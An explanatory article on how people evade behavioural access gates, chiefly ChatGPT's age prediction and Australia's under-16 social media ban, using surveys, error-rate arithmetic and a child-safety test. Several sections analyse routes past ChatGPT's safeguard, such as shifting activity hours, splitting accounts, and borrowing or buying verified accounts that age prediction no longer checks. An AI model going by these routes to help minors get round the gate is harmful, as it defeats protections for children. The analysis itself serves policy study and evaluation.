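# How users game behaviour-based access controls in deployed AI

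## What behavioural gating is and how users respond to it

Behaviour-based access control means deciding what a person may do on an online service based on how their account behaves. Banks use it against fraud, social networks use it against fake accounts, and AI companies now use it as a safety measure. In January 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that it was rolling out a system that estimates whether an account's owner is under 18 and limits the sensitive content the account can reach if it estimates that they are.

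A behavioural gate grants, limits or withdraws access according to how an account behaves and what its user declares. The features it relies on, such as hours of activity, account age, topics or stated age, are called signals. Users produce these signals themselves, so a user who learns which signals a gate uses can often change them.

### Refusals, filters and credentials

AI products usually combine several safeguards that are easy to confuse. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had most of them when it ran on GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. Separate classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) checked for signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to a less capable model. Users who lost access this way could regain it by verifying their identity.

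Developers train refusals into the model itself. Whether it refuses depends mostly on what the user asks, so new and old accounts get roughly the same refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accordingly separates techniques for developing safer models from monitoring and control during deployment, which is where behavioural gates belong.

A request filter also works during deployment, but it judges one message at a time. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a network security guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction between "singular" and "contextual" evaluation. Singular evaluation ignores the user's history. It is faster but can miss an attacker whose requests each look permissible. Contextual evaluation compares each request with what the account has done before, so someone has to keep a record of every user. OpenAI planned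 to move Codex from account-level to request-level checks in most cases, in effect replacing much of a behavioural gate with a filter.

A credential gate requires proof, such as an identity document, a selfie or a hardware key, whereas a user can get past a behavioural gate with a plausible history. A stated age is a signal rather than a credential because nobody checks it.

### From signals to a decision

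The provider first collects signals. On a company network, these might be the time and place of a request and the user's past conduct. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the signals for ChatGPT include the account's age, the times of day the user is active and the general topics they discuss.

A classifier then turns the signals into a score. In the score-based design that NIST describes, the system weights each source of data, combines the weighted values into a level of confidence in the account, and compares that level with a threshold. It grants the requested access if the level is above the threshold, and otherwise denies or limits it. In NIST's example of limited access, a user may read a file but not change it. ChatGPT's gate also limits access without closing the account, and OpenAI applies the more restrictive setting when it is unsure of someone's age.

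The score can change later. NIST gives the examples of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100, and an accountant who logs in from an unfamiliar place in the middle of the night. Each request may look normal by itself but is unusual given the account's history, so the system can raise an alert or demand stronger proof of identity. NIST also warns administrators to expect a "tuning" phase in which the system denies access to people it should admit.

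Those people need a way to appeal. In ChatGPT, an adult placed in the teenage version can submit a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. If the check succeeds, OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account. This replaces the behavioural gate with a credential gate, so anyone who passes the check by deception also avoids age prediction.

### Two kinds of error

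A gate makes a false acceptance when it lets through someone it should have stopped, and a false rejection when it restricts someone it should have let through. The more familiar term "false positive" is ambiguous because it can mean either error. In NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*, an article on fingerprint and face recognition, a phone that unlocks for a stranger has produced a false positive. In OpenAI's account of Codex, a false positive is a legitimate user whom the system has flagged.

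Suppose a service has 1,000 accounts, 100 belonging to minors and 900 to adults, and wants to keep the minors in a restricted version. A classifier gives each account a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means the account is more likely to belong to a minor. The gate restricts every account that scores at or above a set threshold. All the numbers below are invented.

| Threshold | Minors restricted | Minors let through (false acceptances) | Adults restricted (false rejections) | Adults let through |
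|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 55 | 45 | 9 | 891 |
| 50 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 |
| 30 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 catches 15 more minors but restricts 135 more adults, because the two groups' scores overlap. Some adults use the service much as teenagers do, and vice versa. The lower threshold restricts every account that scores between 30 and 50, regardless of the owner's age. Only a better classifier or better signals can reduce both the number of minors missed and the number of adults wrongly restricted.

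The mix of users also matters, because when a gate looks for a rare kind of user, a large share of its restrictions can be mistakes even if its error rate is low. At a threshold of 50, the gate wrongly restricts 5% of adults, but those 45 people make up more than a third of the 125 restricted accounts. At a threshold of 30, wrongly restricted adults make up nearly two thirds of restricted accounts.

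Where to put the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For unlocking a phone, NIST suggests that one wrongful unlocking in 10,000 attempts and one wrongful refusal in 100,000 might be a good balance, since a refused owner can type a password. An easy appeal similarly lets the provider of a behavioural gate tolerate more false rejections, though it shifts some of the burden onto adults who must hand over a selfie.

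### Four ways of responding

People can change their behaviour to get past a gate. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya in which researchers installed an app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones, then paid them to change particular habits. For each additional cent offered per text message, participants sent about 25 more texts in a week.

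Users can also age an account, which means keeping one until its history earns trust, or buying one that is already old. Phone-based lenders in East Africa base credit limits partly on a customer's record. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania cited by Björkegren and colleagues, one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts was to qualify for a bigger loan. Saving for that reason is honest, and a lender may well welcome it. Someone who buys an established account, however, benefits from a history that another person built.

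Misreporting is giving a false age, identity, location or purpose. It doesn't require a sustained change of habits. The same paper describes a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%, apparently to look poorer to programmes that target aid by wealth.

The last response is to leave, either for another account on the same service or for a different product. This movement of misuse is called displacement. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on certain social media platforms since December 2025. *Early days, early insights* (2026), a survey report from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, found that the share of children aged 10 to 15 using Pinterest rose from 16.6% before the ban to 21.8% three months after it. Pinterest was not on eSafety's list of restricted platforms. The figures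 do not establish that the same children left a restricted platform for Pinterest, and eSafety calls them early signals.

Leaving for a competitor is the hardest of these responses for a provider to measure, because the provider has no record of what users do after they leave, as it does for users who stay and change their habits or lie about their age. The count of flagged accounts falls when users leave, just as it would if the gate had deterred them.

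### Why accuracy falls once people know about a gate

Developers train a classifier on records of past behaviour, mostly from people who had no reason to disguise anything, and it finds patterns that hold in that population. Once access depends on those patterns, some people have a reason to behave differently. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) calls this gaming and warns that a classifier's performance may deteriorate sharply as a result. Economists call the broader problem Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

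In the Kenyan experiment's weeks without incentives, participants who made more outgoing calls tended to earn more, so call counts carried some information about income. The researchers then offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings to participants the app classified as high earners. Participants could raise the app's estimate of their income by calling more people, without earning any more. As they did this more, a high call count became weaker evidence of a high income.

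*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* reports that disclosing the payment formula to participants reduced the performance of standard rules by 23%, compared with 9.3% for rules the researchers had designed to anticipate gaming (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025). All participants learned what the app was meant to guess and what sort of data it used, but only some saw the formula. It was explained in plain language, with sliders for working out what a given change in behaviour would earn (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, online appendix).

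Those sturdier rules take account of how hard each behaviour is to change. In the underlying model, the shift in a behaviour equals the reward for it divided by the difficulty of changing it, so a signal that is easy to alter deserves less weight even if it predicted well in the past. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication was easier than incoming, which depends on somebody else. The average length of calls was easier to alter than the variation in their length. Björkegren and colleagues estimated that a participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulating their behaviour 2.5 times easier than one at the 10th. Some people may therefore find evasion easy even when the average evasion cost (the money, time, skill and risk needed to get past a gate and stay past it) is high.

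The experiment establishes the direction of the effect and shows that its size depends on which signals a rule uses, but the 23% figure can't be carried over to AI products. The participants were volunteers, the researchers had invited them to game the rule, and nobody risked losing an account. The rules were also weak to begin with, since a dozen phone habits together explained only about 2% of the variation in income.

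Keeping the rule secret helps only up to a point. People usually know something about a classifier but not everything, and *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines this "hybrid situation". *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) assumes that people will try to improve their outcome even when the rule is hidden. ChatGPT's users have this kind of partial knowledge, since OpenAI's public explanations name several kinds of signal but give no weights. Providers can also retrain the classifier as behaviour shifts, but in simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, repeated retraining sometimes converged slowly and sometimes never settled, because each new rule prompted a new response.

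According to the same paper, gaming can improve a classifier's predictions when the signal is easier to produce for the people a gate should admit than for the people it should stop. This condition is hard to meet with a signal like hours of activity, which almost anyone can change.

### Error, non-enforcement and gaming

A minor may have full access to an adult service because the classifier misjudged them though they did nothing to mislead it, because the provider never applied the gate to their account, or because they deliberately deceived the classifier. Biometrics researchers already separate accidental errors from deception. NIST treats a fake fingerprint as a "presentation attack", which has its own error rates, separate from the rate at which a scanner confuses two honest people.

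The Australian ban shows how much the distinction matters. When eSafety asked children why they still had accounts on restricted platforms, 50.2% said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, which is non-enforcement. Another 18.2% said the platform had estimated their age wrongly, and 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over. The answers total more than 100%, so some children gave more than one reason. The categories are also imprecise, since a wrong estimate may have followed from a false declaration, and some children may have entered a false birth date years before the law existed. An earlier eSafety survey of 898 parents, *Under the new age restrictions*, also found that the most common reason was that the platform had not yet asked.

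An independent study gives a somewhat different picture of enforcement, although the two surveys recruited differently and asked different questions, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents and found that 66% of the under-16s who used their own accounts had met some form of age check. However, the most common check only asked them to state their age, which barely restricts access because any answer is accepted. Between 15% and 19% reported using a "fake" account. Amrit Kaur Purba wrote in a commentary on the study that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one" (quoted in Psychiatric News, *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*).

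Each failure needs its own remedy. Better signals or a different threshold can reduce ordinary error, but they don't help with accounts that the gate never examines. Gaming calls for signals that are harder to fake. Confusing these failures also distorts forecasts. Few Australian children reported using a virtual private network (which hides a user's location) or a parent's help to get around the ban, and eSafety suggests that they may have had little need to. A low rate of gaming under weak enforcement is poor evidence of how people will behave once enforcement tightens.

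## ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026 and planned to extend it to the European Union some weeks later. At the time, OpenAI named four kinds of signal: how long the account had existed, the times of day its owner was usually active, usage patterns over time, and the owner's stated age. A later help page adds the general topics the owner discusses. The list may well change again, since OpenAI said it would use the rollout to learn which signals improve accuracy.

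The system can place someone in the restricted version even if they gave an adult date of birth at sign-up. Because predictions change over time, this can also happen to someone who has had full access for months. OpenAI then emails the user and shows a prompt to verify their age, and the account stays open in the meantime. Three months before the rollout, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to restrict users when their age was in doubt, but OpenAI has not said how uncertain a prediction must be before that default applies.

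On 18 August 2026 OpenAI expanded the restricted version into ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI automatically places users in it if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The company expected to finish the worldwide rollout within two weeks (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

### What a teenager gains by passing as an adult

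The teenage version reduces exposure to graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. It steers students who ask for finished homework towards a tutoring mode. A parent who has linked their account to the teenager's can also set "quiet hours" when the chatbot is unavailable. According to OpenAI's help page on turning 18, these protections and the link to the parent end when an account moves to the adult version. A small drawback of the adult version is that users on the free and Go plans may see ads, which teenagers currently don't, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*.

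Homework gives teenagers less reason to leave the new teen version than one might expect. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US non-profit Common Sense Media, tested that version in August and September 2026. Its paper *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that a reminder about the tutoring mode appeared in 91% of homework runs, but ChatGPT went on to complete the assignment in all 80. ChatGPT did refuse the testers' direct requests for romantic and sexual role play.

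Teenagers would have more reason to pass as adults if ChatGPT allowed erotica, a plan that OpenAI has put on hold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the feature for adults in October 2025, and it became known as "adult mode". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the company delayed it twice and then shelved it indefinitely. OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September the feature still had no launch date, and Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) noted that the usual restrictions still applied to requests for erotic content. Current evidence about how hard teenagers try to pass as adults therefore comes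 from a period when doing so unlocks fairly little.

### The 12% error rate

During the argument over adult mode, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ChatGPT's age prediction system had at one point classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* puts the number of teenagers who use ChatGPT every week at around 100 million. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

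If the classifier had scored all 100 million minors using ChatGPT in a given week and had consistently misclassified 12 per cent of them as adults, 12 million minors would have had adult access that week. They would mostly be the same people from one week to the next.

The classifier's mistakes matter less for minors who gave their real age, because OpenAI puts them in the teenage version anyway. If half of the 100 million had told the truth, a 12% error rate would leave 6 million with adult access. But a false adult age pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer, so the error rate among minors who gave one could be well above 12%. Without knowing how many lied, it is impossible to tell whether 12 million is too high or too low.

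The 12% error rate does not measure gaming. News accounts of the Journal's report don't explain how OpenAI calculated it, but such rates normally come from testing a classifier on accounts whose owners' ages are known. That test doesn't distinguish a 17-year-old who happens to be active at the same hours as adults from one who does so to fool the system. The figure may also date from before the public knew which signals the system used, since The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* says only that the system erred this often "at times". If so, it is closer to a baseline, and any later gaming would add to it.

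Complaints from adults show that the system sometimes places them in the teenage version, but there is no comparable public rate for these false rejections. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* collected complaints from adult subscribers, several of whom seemed to mind the request for a selfie more than the restrictions. One wrote that they would cancel their subscription and delete their account if asked for a selfie.

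ChatGPT has so many users that even a low false rejection rate would restrict millions of adults. OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion weekly users in September 2026. If about 900 million of them are adults, a false rejection rate of 1% would restrict 9 million adults, and a rate of 5% would restrict 45 million. That is about half the 88 million minors the gate would correctly restrict if it missed 12% of minors. These numbers are rough, since the user counts come from different months and the adult error rates are invented. Still, errors on this scale could lead a company to set its threshold more leniently than a policy of "default to the safer version" implies, because each wrongly restricted adult is a customer who may leave.

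### What it would take to change each signal

The table below is inferred from OpenAI's descriptions of its signals, not from data on what teenagers do. OpenAI publishes no weights, so the table can't show how much any one change would affect a prediction.

| Signal | What a teenager would give up | Must the change be kept up? | Does an adult's account supply it at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated age | Nothing at sign-up; afterwards, the existing account | No | Yes |
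| Account age | Waiting time, or the price of an older account | No | Yes, if the account is old |
| Times of day | Use at convenient hours | Yes | Yes, but the new user's hours gradually replace it |
| Usage patterns | Unclear, because OpenAI doesn't define them | Yes | Yes, with the same fading |
| Topics | Help with schoolwork and talk about teenage life | Yes | Yes, with the same fading |

Users can give a false age more easily at sign-up than later, because ChatGPT's settings show an account's age category but don't let the user edit their date of birth. A teenager who gave their real age at sign-up would have to open a new account to claim a false one, and would start again with no history and a recent creation date, while a teenager who lied from the start could keep their original account.

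Account age is the only signal that changes without any effort, but it is weak evidence of adulthood. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, so its oldest accounts are about four years old, and someone who joined at the minimum age of 13 could still be 17. Account age probably matters more in combination with the other signals, because an older account gives the classifier more behaviour to judge. Letting an account age would then help a user pass as an adult only if the behaviour also looked adult, and two years of algebra homework would make the account look like a teenager's.

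To change the times of day they use ChatGPT, a teenager would have to avoid the hours when school leaves them free. Since the system looks at typical times, one unusual night should make little difference, and the teenager would have to keep to the new hours for as long as the system kept checking. That is a burden for someone who uses ChatGPT every day, but hardly one for someone who uses it twice a week. It's also unclear which hours look adult. TechRadar suggests that late-night use might get adults classified as teenagers, though this is the writer's guess. Adult usage patterns are even harder to imitate, because "how and when your account is used" could cover almost anything.

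A typical teenager would lose the most by changing the topics they ask about, because much of ChatGPT's usefulness to them depends on those topics. For example, a teenager who wants to look like an adult can't ask for help with an exam that mostly 16-year-olds take.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots can infer a user's age from ordinary school questions. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) describes an audit of five chatbots, including ChatGPT, between December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers sent each chatbot messages typical of a certain age and then asked it to guess the user's age. Messages written for teenagers included questions about preparing for an advanced computer science exam and getting onto a school football team. After one such message, the chatbots correctly placed the user between 13 and 17 in 78% of trials. They correctly identified children under 13 in only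 19% of trials after one indirect hint, and in 42% after six hints in the same conversation.

Those figures may not apply directly to age prediction. The researchers chose messages typical of an age group, so real conversations would often be less revealing. The audit also used the chatbots without logging in, so a classifier would have had no account history to score. It tested the chatbots' own guesses, while OpenAI's age prediction is a separate system. Parents and teachers also ask about homework, so giving more weight to school topics would restrict more adults.

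A teenager could also avoid giving up any topics by using one account for schoolwork and another for everything else. The second account would then show few school topics. This would weaken the signal most for users willing to manage two accounts, and OpenAI could detect it only by linking the accounts to the same person or device.

A teenager who takes over an adult's account starts with one that looks adult on every signal. If the teenager becomes its only user, their own hours and topics gradually replace the adult's, and a later prediction may move the account into the teenage version. If a parent and child share the account, it keeps showing adult behaviour, but the parent may also be able to read the child's conversations. For a teenager who wants privacy, that could be a bigger deterrent than the classifier.

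### Why a verified account is worth borrowing or buying

OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once Persona has confirmed that its owner is an adult, so the user no longer has to keep up adult behaviour. The exemption applies to the account, so if somebody else starts using it a month later, the classifier that might have detected new hours and new topics is no longer running. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI never receives either, so neither company can compare a later user with the original image. This is a sensible privacy rule, but OpenAI would have to ask for fresh proof to find out whether the account had changed hands.

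A teenager with an unverified adult account has to keep using it the way an adult would for it to stay adult, but with a verified account they only have to get access once. This should make verified accounts more attractive to borrow from a relative or buy from a stranger, although the seller could take a bought account back or OpenAI could suspend it for some other reason. This is an inference from how the exemption works, not evidence that teenagers are buying such accounts. The section on resale covers the trade in verified accounts.

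The supply of verified accounts also depends partly on how often the system misclassifies adults as minors. ChatGPT's age settings don't offer verification to accounts that the system already considers adult, so many of the adults who verify will be people it restricted by mistake. A lower threshold for restricting accounts would lead more adults to verify and increase the number of accounts permanently outside age prediction. Nobody outside the company knows how large this effect is.

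OpenAI could keep age prediction running on verified accounts and ask for a new selfie when behaviour changed sharply. That would make a transferred account less valuable, but it would bring back false rejections for people who had already proved their age. It would also remove a privacy option, since OpenAI currently lets eligible users opt out of age prediction by verifying their age.

### What the October 2026 test covered

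The Youth AI Safety Institute published its assessment of ChatGPT for Teens on 7 October 2026. Most of its test accounts had a stated age under 18, so they got the teenage version without age prediction. The institute tested age detection with several more accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Testers posing as young adolescents used these accounts to send about 1,000 different prompts over seven days, in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They talked about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing their parents' permission. Eventually they said outright that they were 13.

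None of the accounts moved to the teenage version. ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was a minor, and in some cases repeated the correct age, but the account kept its adult settings and the testers never received a request to verify. The chatbots in the earlier audit also recognised most users who gave their age directly, but none blocked a child it had identified.

This result is hard to reconcile with a 12% miss rate. If the institute had used only three accounts, each with an independent 12% chance of being missed, all three would be missed about once in 580 attempts. The accounts were not independent, because they shared a testing team, a region and a style of use, so this calculation exaggerates how surprising the result is. Even so, the result suggests that the 12% figure doesn't apply to new accounts with a false adult age and a week of activity.

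One possible explanation is that the system needs more than a week of history before it overrides a stated age. The institute saw a similar pattern with parental alerts. More than a dozen new accounts produced no alerts despite explicit conversations about self-harm, suicide or eating disorders, and the four alerts the institute received came from accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI told the institute that parent and teenager accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the accounts without alerts had been linked for longer. This is only weak evidence about age prediction, because the two features may run on separate systems.

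Alternatively, the test accounts may not yet have been subject to age prediction, or the testers may not have behaved much like real teenagers. About 140 prompts a day, some during school hours, is heavy use for a 13-year-old. The institute has asked OpenAI which accounts are subject to prediction and how quickly protections should start. The reason for the delay makes little difference to a child. Fowler (2026) presents the institute's results in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* and argues that seven days is already a long time to spend in the adult version without protections.

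Apart from giving a false age at registration, the testers did not try to game the system. They were trying to get caught, and none of them hid their topics, shifted their hours or used an account with an adult's history. The test did not measure an error rate, which would need many more accounts and a comparison group of real adults. It also didn't cover 16- and 17-year-olds, whose behaviour is closer to an adult's, or accounts several months old. All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to its summary page, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the institute takes some of its funding from industry, including companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial independence.

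### Whether teenagers game the signals

There is little direct evidence that teenagers alter their hours, topics or account history to pass as adults on ChatGPT, and none of the published tests and news reports discussed here documents a case. OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight outside researchers and experts, warned that minors would almost certainly find ways into adult mode, according to Engadget's account of the Journal's report. In its January announcement, OpenAI mentions "attempts to bypass our safeguards" but doesn't say how many there were or what they involved.

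False ages are much better documented, including in the Australian surveys of children who kept their social media accounts. If the institute's result is typical, a false age at sign-up may be all a teenager needs, at least for the first week. Teenagers would then have no reason to give up homework help or chat at odd hours to defeat a classifier that hadn't acted. They also have less to gain from defeating it because there is no adult mode.

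Outsiders would also struggle to see successful gaming, because a teenager who imitates an adult well enough looks like an adult in the data. OpenAI is better placed to look for it, because it learns through Persona that some users are under 18. It could check whether those who had claimed to be adults changed when they used ChatGPT or what they discussed after January 2026, when it first named its signals, or after it added topics to the list. Minors who attempt verification are probably bolder than average, so the result would not represent all teenagers, but it would be the first measurement of gaming in ChatGPT's age prediction.

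## Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s

Australia offers better evidence than ChatGPT on how teenagers respond to an age gate, because researchers surveyed Australian teenagers before and after the gate was introduced. Since 10 December 2025, certain social media platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from creating or keeping accounts. When the law took effect, eSafety considered it to cover ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube.

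The law restricts accounts, so a 13-year-old can still watch public videos without logging in. It sets no penalty for children or their parents. The duty falls on the companies, which at first faced fines of up to A$49.5 million.

According to Barnes and colleagues, the law lets a platform choose its own methods if they are effective and proportionate, but the platform must deal with existing accounts, new accounts and attempts at circumvention. Before the start date, eSafety told companies that relying on users to state their own age would not be enough. Because the duty concerns the steps a company takes, finding a 14-year-old with an account does not by itself prove a breach. eSafety also needs evidence of how the company looks for such accounts.

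### How platforms judge a user's age

Users can easily lie about their date of birth when a platform asks for it. A selfie check, in which software estimates the user's age from their face, is harder to pass, but many 15-year-olds look 16. The Age Verification Providers Association's *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia*, a response from the industry that sells age checks, accepts selfies as genuine age assurance only if the platform applies a buffer, passing only people whose estimated age is some margin above 16. The buffer reduces false acceptances but sends more real 16- and 17-year-olds to another check. An identity document is stronger evidence, provided the platform also confirms that it belongs to the person presenting it.

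Platforms can also infer age from an account's activity. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses an AI system to scan profiles and posts for hints of a user's age, such as a mention of a birthday party or their grade at school (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). This behavioural gate is much like ChatGPT's age prediction. A platform can use it to choose which accounts must pass a selfie or document check.

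eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), its first compliance report, found that some platforms let under-16s repeat the same age check until it gave a result of 16 or over. If a check wrongly passed a particular 15-year-old one time in five and each attempt were independent, five attempts would give that child a 67% chance of passing at least once. Attempts by the same person are not independent, so the true gain is probably smaller, but a vendor's error rate for a single attempt would still understate how many children get through. The report also found that messages on some platforms encouraged children to try an age check even after they had declared an age under 16.

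### What the BMJ study measured

Barnes and colleagues recruited 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the law took effect and surveyed 408 of them again about three months afterwards. Two thirds of the sample lived in New South Wales. The researchers recruited mainly through parents, using advertisements, newsletters and mailing lists, and required a parent's consent. Families in which a child hides their social media use may therefore be under-represented.

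At the follow-up, 86% of those aged 12 to 13 and 89% of those aged 14 to 15 had used at least one restricted platform in the previous week, down from 95% and 98% before the ban. Among the under-16s still using these platforms, with or without their own account, 66% had encountered some form of age check.

The two-thirds figure is not the share who got around a check. The paper's detailed results show that platforms had asked 39% of users aged 14 to 15 how old they were, which was the most common single method. The industry association mistakenly gives 39% or less as the share exposed to any age assurance measure, and the paper's discussion uses similar wording. Platforms asked 13% of the younger users and 27% of those aged 14 to 15 for a selfie, and required 5% and 11%, respectively, to photograph an official identity document.

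The study also asked users how they had reached the restricted platforms. Respondents could name more than one route.

| Route | Age 12–13 (119 users) | Age 14–15 (176 users) | Age 16 and over (96 users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own account | 54% | 68% | 94% |
| Someone else's account | 29% | 9% | 4% |
| Fake account | 15% | 19% | 7% |
| Private browsing | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| Virtual private network or proxy | 3% | 2% | 0% |

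Younger children borrowed accounts about three times as often as 14- and 15-year-olds, possibly because they more often use a parent's device, though the study didn't cover the reasons. A borrowed social media account comes with its owner's stated age and history, as a borrowed ChatGPT account does.

The law allows 16-year-olds, the oldest group in the paper, to hold accounts, yet 7% of them used a fake one, perhaps for privacy or jokes. This is a rough comparison for the 15% to 19% of under-16s who used one, some of whom would probably have done so without the ban. The paper gives no pre-ban figure for fake accounts, so it can't show how many under-16s used them in response to the law.

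The study mainly aimed to estimate whether the ban reduced social media use, but it was too small to give a clear answer. It used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just below a cut-off with people just above it. If the ban worked, daily use should jump at age 16. But only 87 participants were close enough to 16 to be included in the analysis of daily use. The estimated gap was about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from minus 92 to plus 83 points, so the result is compatible with almost any effect.

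The simpler before-and-after figures suggest the ban may have had a modest effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 to 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over, so the gap between the groups grew from 2 percentage points to 20. However, turning 16 brings other changes in Australia, such as becoming eligible for a learner's driving licence, and most of the data was self-reported. Screenshots of phone use from some participants were consistent with their answers about time spent.

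### Five million removed accounts

The official counts make the ban look much more effective. Platforms restricted access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact* reports that they had removed more than 310,000 further accounts by March, bringing the total to about 5 million.

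Those are counts of accounts, and one child can have several. *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, the protocol for a separate study, cites a preliminary estimate that account deactivations would affect about 1,194,000 young people. Five million accounts would be an average of about four each.

That is more accounts than children appear to have been using. In eSafety's survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15, those who had an account before the ban averaged about 2.6 restricted platforms on which they had an account and which they had recently used. Multiplying that by 1,194,000 gives some 3.1 million accounts. The comparison is crude, because the survey counts at most one account per platform and leaves out platforms a child had not used in the past four weeks, but it suggests that the removals included many dormant or duplicate accounts, and perhaps some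 that belonged to older people.

Children's own reports show a smaller change. The share of children with at least one restricted account fell from 52.4% before the ban to 42.1% three months after it. Adding up the shares for each platform gives about 136 accounts per 100 children before the ban and 110 after, a fall of roughly a fifth. About 37% of children had an account at both times, 13% had lost or given up every account, and 5% had an account after the ban but not before.

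Children also kept using platforms after losing accounts. The share of children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, and most of those who no longer had any account still used at least one. Some may have watched as guests, and others may have borrowed an account. A platform can therefore report success after removing a child's account even if the child keeps using it in a way that gives it less information about their age.

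### Did teenagers beat the checks?

BMJ Group's announcement of the study by Barnes and colleagues said the researchers argued that many under-16s were actively bypassing the restrictions. Courtney Barnes called fake and borrowed accounts "clear evidence of circumvention" in the University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds*. The computer security professor Alan Woodward concluded that "a simple ban is ineffective" (quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association*).

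In a survey of students reported in The Educator's *Earlier social media use linked to poorer teen mental health*, 35% planned to find a way to keep using their accounts despite the ban, another 34% planned to keep using social media without an account, and only a quarter planned to stop.

The Age Verification Providers Association replies that platforms had barely switched the checks on, so teenagers had little to get around. Its members would profit from stricter checks, but the surveys support much of its case. A third of the under-16 users in the BMJ study had met no check, and the most common check was a question about their age. Half of the children in eSafety's survey who still had an account said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. One parent reported that their daughter's accounts stayed open even though she had signed up with her real date of birth, which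 was enough to identify her as under 16 without inferring anything from her behaviour.

The association's argument is less convincing where platforms did run a real check. eSafety asked 357 children why they still held accounts, and 18.2% said a platform's check had got their age wrong. Another 12% had used some other trick, such as make-up or someone else's identity document. A parent had helped 10.9%, and 8.5% had opened a new account after losing one. Appeals, which are meant to correct false rejections, also produced some false acceptances, with 2.5% recovering an account that way.

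eSafety put the question only to children who still had an account, which leaves out those whom a check had removed. If a selfie check stopped nine children in ten, most of those nine would not have been asked. These percentages therefore show how the remaining children kept their accounts, but not how often the checks failed or how often each method of getting past them worked.

"The platform hasn't asked me" is also an ambiguous answer. eSafety treats it as platform inaction, which must be right in many cases. But a platform that infers age from activity has no reason to contact users it judges to be over 16, so a child it misclassifies won't be asked either. Some of the 50.2% may therefore be false acceptances by a working behavioural gate, caused by ordinary error or by a false age that the classifier weighted too heavily. Platforms' internal records could distinguish these explanations,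 which a survey of children can't do.

Differences between platforms weakly suggest that misreporting matters more once a platform starts asking users their age. On YouTube, 48.7% of the remaining under-16 account holders said they had not been asked their age, and 29.9% said they had listed an age of 16 or over. On Facebook, the figures were 28.2% and 34.5%. However, only about 90 children in the survey had a Facebook account, and they may have lied about their age when they joined.

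Britain provides some evidence about stricter age checks. Barnes and colleagues cite falls of 30% to 50% in access to pornographic websites after checks began there, and a surge of more than 1,000% in some subscriptions to virtual private networks (VPNs). The industry association traced the VPN figure to sellers' publicity, which gave percentages without subscriber counts. It cites instead a survey of 2,018 British children by the charity Childnet, in which 23% had started using a VPN in the previous three months, compared with 21% a year earlier. This suggests that children did not drive the surge. It doesn't rule out their use of borrowed accounts or false documents, which may be more useful to an Australian teenager than a disguised location.

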